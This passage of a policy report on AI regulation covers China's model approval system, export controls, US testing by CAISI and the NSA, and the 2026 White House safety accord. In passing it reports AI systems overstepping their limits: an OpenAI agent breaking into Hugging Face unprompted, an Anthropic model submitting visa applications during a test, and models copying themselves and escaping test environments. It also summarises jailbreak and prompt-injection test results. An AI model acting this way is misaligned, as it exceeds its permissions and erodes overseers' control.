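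Thresholds also have drawbacks. The French study suggests that some companies will stay just below them. Developers with little money can also build dangerous models, and this risk grows as training becomes cheaper. An exemption broad enough to protect competition will at some point exempt a model the law was meant to cover.

Because the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is based on computing power instead of revenue, its strictest duties apply to the leading American companies but not to most of the Chinese companies a few months behind them. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5 and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. The main Chinese models of 2025 from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI needed between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24, at most half the threshold, and only one Chinese model, from Alibaba, probably exceeded it. The Commission can extend the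 duties to a model below the threshold because of its abilities.

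## China's experience of regulating AI while catching up

China is the closest thing to a real test of the claim that regulating AI makes a country lose the AI race. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that for the past four years China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world, and that its companies largely caught up with America's over the same period. He made this argument in June 2026 against people who had cited competition with China to block Trump's first draft order. How much China's experience proves depends on what its rules require, how strictly officials have applied them, and what else sped up or slowed down Chinese developers.

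### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

China began with a lot of investment in AI and very few rules for it. In 2017, when the government set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, Chinese start-ups' share of global investment in AI companies rose from 11% to 48%, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025).

China's first binding AI rules, of March 2022, dealt with recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see next in a news, video or shopping app. The Communist Party worried that this software was replacing its official top stories with a personal selection. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, made companies register their algorithms, and platforms added a switch for turning recommendations off. The regulator also told companies to "actively transmit positive energy", which was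 too vague to enforce. In January 2023 it added rules on deepfakes, which required labels on synthetic media and real-name registration for the services that make it.

In April 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, China's regulator published draft rules on generative AI. They would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and all their models' answers, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars held meetings and published suggested amendments, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version of July 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The Measures are still the rules that matter most to developers.

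Later rules moved beyond political content. In March 2025 regulators adopted a rule, effective that September, requiring AI-generated material to be marked with both a visible notice and hidden data in the file. Sheehan adds that the government has since turned its attention to psychological harm to users and jobs lost to AI.

### How a model gets approved

A company that wants to offer a generative model to the Chinese public must first register it with the government and test it with thousands of questions on subjects that officials consider sensitive, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The company must also screen its training data in a similar way. A standards committee associated with the regulator wrote the detailed requirements, and the regulator's specialists audit companies' compliance.

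A model can fail 200 of 2,000 questions and still pass, which is a strong clue to the purpose of the system. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the Party can tolerate this because a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a stray remark about Tiananmen damages the Party's control far less than a post that millions of people share. Nobody would accept the same failure rate in a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

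This amounts to a licensing system for releases, with no fixed limit on how long approval takes. At first, some companies waited several months for an answer, and others saw the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial uses of the technology. The process then sped up. The regulator registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, though the monthly rate less than doubled because the rules were in force for only about half of 2023.

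China's best models were far behind American ones when the rules took effect. By Epoch AI's measure, the gap was widest in May 2024 and about six months shorter by the end of 2025. DeepSeek's releases in early 2025 reduced the market value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Sheehan's explanation

Sheehan does not think regulation helped China catch up, and he does not want Washington to copy it. He argues mainly that policy matters much less than capital, research talent and computing power. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and the money to build large systems.

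Talent explains more of China's progress than the other advantages do. Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at leading AI conferences in 2022. Capital helped Chinese companies keep competing, but they had far less of it than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Sheehan accepts that this gap exists, and credits American money and chips with restoring part of the American lead over the past year.

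Sheehan's other explanation is the way China regulates. Officials call their method "small, fast, flexible". They issue a narrow rule on one problem, see how it works, and reuse its tools in the next rule. For example, they adapted the 2022 algorithm registry for chatbots. They have not passed a comprehensive AI law like the European Union's. They often leave the details to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 but learned from years of meetings with developers, which Sheehan says made enforcement more reasonable. He sees a possible American equivalent in CAISI, whose technical staff already test models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

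This part of the argument is plausible but hard to check, because the regulators gained experience in the same years that their superiors wanted them to go easier on the industry.

### How far the Chinese case carries

China's rules mostly protect censorship. A model can give the approved answer on Taiwan and still help someone break into a bank, so China's record is no evidence that safety tests prevent disasters. It is much better evidence of how regulation affects the speed of development, because a month-long review delays a developer equally whether a censor or a biologist conducts it. Chinese developers also had to work with screened training data.

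But the Chinese system controls what companies offer to the public. A developer waiting for approval could keep training its next model, so the delays did not necessarily accumulate. China has therefore tested mandatory approval before release, but its experience provides almost no evidence about limiting the pace of training, as Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would.

Officials also applied the rules less strictly when they needed growth. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosens control when it feels weak. In 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and ruined the private tutoring industry with little hesitation. By the time it wrote the chatbot rules, ChatGPT had shown that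 China was behind, growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. The government softened the draft, put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law and gave its economic planning agency a larger role.

China's experience is hard to use as proof that regulation is harmless, because the Chinese government evidently believed that strict rules would slow its companies down and relaxed them for that reason. People in Party circles often say that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which is close to what Bessent says about America. If Beijing had enforced the April draft as written, DeepSeek might not have caught up.

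Several other factors, with differing effects, make the comparison harder to interpret. American chip controls held Chinese developers back, so without them China might have caught up faster under the same rules. Singer and Sheehan think the effect was modest at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls. Chan thinks the controls slowed China but also pushed its developers towards more efficient designs, such as models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text.

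Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026, said that China's successes should increasingly be seen as part of a state-backed campaign to extract and steal American technology. Chan considers the campaigns serious but does not believe they explain all of China's progress. To the extent that Mahmood is right, learning from American models saved Chinese companies time, which helped offset the delays caused by regulators. The leading company has nobody to copy, so the same delay might set OpenAI back more than it did DeepSeek.

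No one knows how fast China's AI industry would have advanced without the rules. If the companies that left generative AI in 2023 had stayed, they might have achieved nothing, or one of them might have produced a model like DeepSeek's a year before DeepSeek did.

Even allowing for these objections, China's experience shows that a country can require approval before release and remain competitive. China did this for three years and narrowed the gap with the United States, despite having fewer chips and less money. People who oppose a particular American rule for fear of China therefore need to show how long a delay it would cause. This would be difficult for the June order, under which testing is voluntary and lasts 30 days. If the rule were a licensing system that also covered training, they could reasonably reply that China has never tried one.

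### What Beijing thinks about severe risks

China's official statements on AI safety are hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A call for AI *anquan* may refer to censoring content, protecting systems from hackers or keeping a system under its operators' control.

Chinese concern about catastrophic risks from AI began among scientists, and *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces it to about 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, a laboratory director who has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on systems that improve themselves until they far surpass humans. It warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in warning that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction.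 Scientists like these have more influence in China than their counterparts do in America, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies while business leaders mostly stay out of public debates.

The leadership gradually adopted some of their language. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping presented a set of principles that included keeping AI under human control, and a few weeks later China signed the declaration of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Sheehan was cautious about the signature because it committed China to nothing and let it stay in the international talks. He gave more weight to a Party document of July 2024 that called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, after food, medicines and biological hazards, while the document covered AI-generated content elsewhere. The Party apparently had in mind dangers like a natural disaster or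 an epidemic.

Around the start of 2025, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments much like those international developers had made in Seoul the year before. A few weeks later, experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Xi told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

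Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that China must "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision to favour open-weight models whatever the danger. Webster points out that Xi's next point was about security and control, and that Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control.

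These statements show real concern, but so far they have produced much less binding law than the Party's worries about content. None of the rules Sheehan describes requires developers to test whether their models can build a weapon or evade their operators. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks China could easily adapt its existing review of new models to safety. China already has the legal framework, and companies are used to handing over their models. But finding a model's hidden hacking skills takes different expertise from checking its answers about Tiananmen, so the regulator would have to hire or borrow people with that expertise.

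### Whether China will close its best models

Beijing may first act on severe risk by controlling who gets China's models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in July, said that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on overseas access, partly because Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the officials. The government had earlier shown signs of seeing AI companies as strategic property. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial authorities screened DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff had given up their passports.

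On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. They could also restrict models with at least two trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control".

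The draft controls have wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections, and that the controls would not apply to technology already public. Open-source exports would get simplified licences. So a company would apparently still need permission to publish the weights of a very large new model, but not to sell answers from it. Developers had to begin registering certain transfers at once, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

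DeepSeek and MiniMax had clearance for overseas use within ten days. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that companies could keep selling "as usual". In the Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

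Webster's account of China's motives supports this reading. He says open models bring China attention, customers for its cloud companies and perhaps goodwill, and undercut expensive American products. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, since the state watches its internet closely and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could change it. An attack on Chinese banks by a Chinese model, for example, might prompt Beijing to rethink its policy as Mythos prompted the White House to.

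### Chinese models in American companies

Another version of the race argument is about customers instead of laboratories. If safety rules make American models more expensive, slower to be released or harder to get, users will switch to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and no American agency has approved. America would then lose both the market and the safety its rules were meant to provide.

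American companies have adopted Chinese models. Their share of the world's AI workloads reportedly rose from 1% in late 2024 to about 30% at the end of 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The two Republican chairmen who led that investigation published their findings on 20 November 2026.

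Some of the best evidence of how widely Americans use Chinese models comes from the companies that use them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of this use.

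The chairmen compare this to what happened with Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the company's telephone equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that AI models are harder to trace than equipment, because a developer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

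Yet the findings give little support to the idea that safety rules drove companies to Chinese models. The chairmen attribute adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and to the lack of a competitive American open-weight model. None of their five main findings mentions American safety rules. The timing does not fit either, because most of the reported growth came in 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's reporting duties and before California's SB 53 took effect. American companies kept their best models closed because they earn more that way, as Chan explains, and no law required them to.

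Restrictions may matter more in future. A committee aide told CNBC, in remarks quoted on Slashdot, that companies and "cyber defenders" should not have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. The worry about defenders is fair, because someone who protects a hospital's network and cannot get access to a model like Mythos may well use the best Chinese model available. MacCarthy writes that Washington will find it hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models after the June export directive showed that American ones could become unavailable overnight. Both examples involve limits on access for security reasons, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework would not lead anyone to switch to a Chinese model.

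*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. Besides an American open-weight programme, they want companies to list the AI components in their products, and they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the article, thinks the chairmen's report is important because it explains the risks of America's failure to compete seriously in cheap open-source models. He also expects companies to keep ignoring security to save money upfront. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and brings security flaws into foreign systems even if Beijing does nothing.

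Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026) called the investigation political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an interest in saying so, but MacCarthy agrees about the costs. He suspects that a general ban would protect American AI companies as high tariffs protect American carmakers. The chairmen's proposal is narrower than the ban he criticises, and a restriction on power stations and defence contractors seems easier to justify than one on restaurant deliveries. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. It does not remove the risk of flaws hidden in the models.

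A ban on American companies using Chinese models would also do nothing to stop attackers from using them. The chairmen report that by September 2026 the newest open-weight model from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. They say a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can remove its safeguards. They also cite attacks on South Korean banks that autumn in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

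MacCarthy would instead hold American and Chinese models to the same tests for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open-weight model only if it had passed. This would address the complaint that safety rules favour Chinese developers, because an untested Chinese model would lose its easiest route to American customers. But people could still download it from a site abroad, and the most determined would include those the tests were meant to stop.

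## Government testing of AI models as national-security work

MacCarthy's proposal to apply the same tests to American and Chinese models would extend work the American government already does. Much of that work appeals to intelligence and defence officials who have no particular interest in safety regulation.

An agency that tests a model before release learns what the model can do before foreign spies and criminals can use it. The agency can also warn people who need time to prepare. A model like Mythos finds software flaws for whoever runs it, so banks, hospitals and power companies are safer if they can repair their systems before an attacker gets the same model. The agency may also find that it wants to use the model itself.

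Testing American models helps predict what attackers will have next. Most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the closed ones, so a closed model's hacking skill in December is a fair guide to what anyone may be able to download by the following summer. Testers can also examine Chinese open-weight models without asking permission, and so learn how close a rival is and what risks American users of those models are taking.

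A safety regulator would want much the same information as an intelligence agency, but it would also want the developer to remove a dangerous ability or restrict access to it. The agency may be content to know about the ability first.

### What CAISI and its British counterpart test

CAISI examines unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Both companies promised it access to major new models before and after release, and other large technology companies have since agreed to share theirs.

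In late 2024, the American office and British testers jointly ran the first pre-release tests, which covered biology, hacking and software development. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 American hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Officials can use such results to track how fast an ability is growing, but testing doesn't itself fix any problems.

Testing a product's defences can lead directly to repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

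That month CAISI also published its first report on DeepSeek. Agents built on the company's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so its comparisons with foreign products deserve careful reading. Still, the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

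Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The British government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a criminal misuse team, which it runs jointly with the interior ministry. The US government renamed its equivalent office four months later.

The British institute nevertheless studies loss of control more openly than its American counterpart. In a December 2025 review of its first two years of testing, it reported that models' success rate on simplified versions of the tasks needed to copy themselves had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It had also broken through the safeguards of every system it tested, although this was getting harder. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse and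 more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

Neither institute can compel a company to cooperate. Britain's is in the weaker position because the leading developers are American and the British government has fewer ways to pressure them. The two institutes share work, as they did in their assessment of Kimi K3.

### The June order step by step

In his order of 2 June 2026, Trump gave the main role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Much of the text is about cyber defence. The part on frontier models tells officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary procedure that works roughly as follows:

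1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified set of tests of the model's hacking abilities.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
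5. The developer releases the model to the public when it chooses.

In the White House text, the 30 days run before the model goes to trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described the month as early access shared by the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure, but the order gives the operators access after the government and doesn't say how long that access lasts. If it lasted another month, a model would reach the public two months after the government first saw it. The order might add little delay for a model as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from the public anyway, but it would add more for a developer that had planned to launch immediately.

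The order does not mention CAISI. The commerce secretary is only consulted on the design of the tests and the procedure, through the director of the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. When deciding whether a model is covered, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and other defence officials, as appropriate. The order does not mention the Commerce Department for this decision.

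The practical case for this choice is that the NSA knows which systems foreign hackers attack and how, and it can build tests from software flaws that the government has not made public. An open standards office could not easily do so. But CAISI has spent more than two years working with AI companies to learn how to test their models. If the NSA ignored this experience, it would have to repeat a lot of work, and the order does not prevent the two agencies from cooperating.

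A model's weights are valuable to spies, and a copy on a government computer gives them another target. The order therefore makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protections, limits on use and disclosure, and safeguards against insiders. It does not say whether the government gets the weights or only a connection to the model, whereas Warner's bill specifies the weights.

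The order names the Treasury, a less obvious choice, first among the three departments that design the scheme. Bessent already helped to run AI policy, and banks had been among the first to worry about Mythos. He also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, with help from the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. If hundreds of organisations search the same programs with the same model, they will find many of the same flaws and overwhelm the software's maintainers with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, check the findings, decide which flaws need repair first and distribute the repairs. Companies take part voluntarily.

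Another passage directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence, including covered models where appropriate. These institutions seldom have a security team that could act on an early warning, so this help may benefit them as much as the tests do.

The clause on licensing states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models. The order also does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But the clause limits only how officials may read that section, and leaves the government's other powers in place. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

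### The longer draft

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but it is not clear when that period was shortened. According to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), published in Lawfare, the signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, the day after Trump called off the ceremony. The length of the review may have been almost the only later change. Or officials may have shortened it before the leak, in which case Trump's objections delayed the order more than they altered it.

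The shorter period hurts defenders less than a two-thirds cut might seem to, because much of the repair work can happen after the first month, when trusted partners have the model. A developer can also extend that stage if the partners find serious flaws. The NSA loses more, because it has 30 days instead of 90 to work out what an unfamiliar system can do. Its testers are therefore more likely to miss abilities that users later discover with better tools and instructions.

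### The September accord and the order on a name

Trump signed two documents about AI on 29 September 2026. One was an executive order that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far beyond human ability. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord uses it to mean AI in general. The change is likely to cause confusion because Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence in the older sense.

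The other document was the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed it for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

Each company committed to four layers of control. It would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An outside auditor would also assess the controls. A committee of independent board members would receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

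The accord covers much more of a developer's work than the June order does. It applies during training, when a model can already escape its test environment, and it names biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. It also deals directly with models that act against their operators' wishes. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws".

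The arrangement resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. In finance, though, the law specifies what the accounts must contain, a public body inspects the auditors, and executives can go to prison for certifying false figures. The accord has no equivalent requirements, inspections or penalties, and AI auditors do not yet have an accepted standard for what counts as a safe model.

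### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for a campaign against California's SB 1047.

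The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Intelligence chiefs also do not usually lead what *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls broad domestic discussions of technology and economic policy. The earlier career of Clayton, the intelligence chief chosen, may explain his appointment better than his present job does. During Trump's first term, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees auditors, company boards and the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He may allow AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

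The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force decided that the president's science advisers will write a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use science, and "model control and accountability". It also decided that Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and failed safeguards. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

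Their first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, and it had little to do with foreign enemies. The four leaders responded by warning all AI companies that late notification, weak corrective action and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

On 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed on the first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives these dates, taken from a White House statement.

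| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

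The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the standards due in January as "minimum internal standards". If each company writes its own, an auditor hired in December will start work before the standards exist and may then have to judge the company by rules it chose itself. Such an audit could still reveal that a company breaks its own rules, but it could not show the public whether those rules are good enough or weaker than another company's.

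### Whether this safety is free

Huang said at the September meeting that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers, so Huang obviously benefits if none of them slows down. But his claim is close to true for the measures adopted so far. Hiring an auditor does not delay a training run. The government's access under the June order lasts at most a month, and the developer can work on its next model during that time. OpenAI lost a day to the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and ended up with a better product.

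Supporters can add that the government gets this quickly. Congress had debated AI for more than three years without passing a general safety law, while the two-page accord was agreed over lunch. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

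The claim becomes doubtful when a test finds a problem that nobody can fix in a day. Suppose the NSA discovers that a new model can disable a regional power grid and that its safeguards are easy to remove. The developer can delay the release and lose time to its competitors, or it can release the model, in which case the test has protected only the agencies and partners who heard about the result. Voluntary testing puts little burden on developers when it finds few problems or ones that are easy to fix. But for the dangers that worry officials most, someone must still be willing to delay a product, and the June order and the accord leave that decision to the company.

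### Companies that refuse, and companies that cut corners

A voluntary scheme binds only developers who agree to it, and the most careless are presumably the least likely to agree. In the model of the race described earlier, safety standards help because nobody can gain by going below them, but developers can still gain by breaking a promise that carries no penalty. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued after the signing that only liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks.

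Even a company that intends to be careful can give way to pressure. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before one of the models broke into Hugging Face, and that the company ignored those concerns. Executives had called for faster testing. An internal safety team like the one the accord requires would have faced the same deadlines and executives, although an outside auditor and a board committee would have given staff someone else to tell.

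Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that the six signatories include the developers of nearly all the leading American models, so the absence of other developers matters less than it seems. They also argue that cooperation produces better tests. Testers learn most from a version of the model without its usual safeguards and from engineers who explain how it works. A rule could require a company to provide both, but it would be hard to write one that required the company to be helpful, and a company acting under compulsion might provide only the minimum and involve its lawyers.

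A further reply is that the companies are not free to refuse, because the government buys their products, controls their exports and has shown that it will use its powers. This is probably true. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies would be "policing each other", and the government's power over them would explain why he could say this while his officials warned them about what they would not tolerate. But this reply also supports much of the critics' case. If companies are punished for refusing, the scheme is compulsory in practice but lacks the published criteria, equal treatment and right of appeal to a court that a law would provide. A company on good terms with the White House could expect gentler treatment than one that had criticised it.

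Courts may do some of the enforcing. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated a California law against computer fraud. A company that had promised the president that it would prevent such break-ins would find it harder to argue in court that one was unforeseeable. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, which pursue people who use a model for crime or espionage. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive their customers.

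### What the public does not learn

Under the June order, both the tests and the threshold are classified, and officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order does not require them to tell anyone else. A hospital choosing between two models would not learn which had done worse, independent scientists could not check the method, and most members of Congress would have to legislate without the results. Officials have told voters who worry about AI that the danger is a hoax, and those voters would have to trust the same officials about the tests.

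The case for keeping some of this work secret is strong. A detailed report on how a model broke into a bank's software would help other attackers, and developers could train their models on published test questions, which is why CAISI kept some of its DeepSeek tests private. Yet the American and British institutes have published scores, comparisons and a description of their methods without publishing the tasks. The NSA could do the same for models already on the market, because a summary would reveal little that an attacker could not find out by using the models.

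Putting an intelligence agency in charge also creates a conflict of interest. The NSA protects American systems, but it also uses undisclosed software flaws to break into foreign ones. If a model finds hundreds of new flaws, someone must decide whether to have them repaired or keep them secret for such attacks. The agency kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. After hackers stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, the WannaCry attackers used the tool in 2017 to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

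The order partly addresses this worry by putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for repairs. The Treasury has no hacking operations to protect, and it must satisfy many worried banks. The government also has an established process in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw. But the NSA advises the clearinghouse, and the order does not require officials to report every flaw they find while testing a model. A civilian tester such as CAISI would have less reason to keep flaws secret, which is a good argument for leaving the testing with the Commerce Department, as Representative Trahan wants.

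### What a security test leaves out

The June order defines a covered model by its hacking skill alone. It would therefore exclude a model that could help someone make a biological virus, or one that deceived its operators, if that model wasn't also especially good at hacking. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This directive fits the case of a criminal who sends an agent to steal data much better than it fits that of the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

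By October the administration had widened its view to include loss of control. The accord deals with models that misbehave on their own, the science advisers' report will cover control of models, and the task force took up a runaway visa application as its first case. It seems that a security framing can include loss of control, because a break-in by a disobedient model looks much like any other break-in. But it may still favour the forms of loss of control that resemble an attack. A security agency would find it harder to notice a model that quietly gave misleading results to the researchers building its successor. The British institute's tests of copying and control come closer to that problem than a hacking score does.

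Neither the June order nor the four steps of the accord address discrimination, harm to children or job losses, and Britain told its institute not to work on bias. One can defend this division of labour on the grounds that experts in computer attacks are not the right people to judge whether a recruitment tool treats women fairly, and that an office with few staff does better with a short list of severe risks, but only if someone else deals with the omitted harms. Congress has not, while state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and on software that makes decisions about people.

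## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

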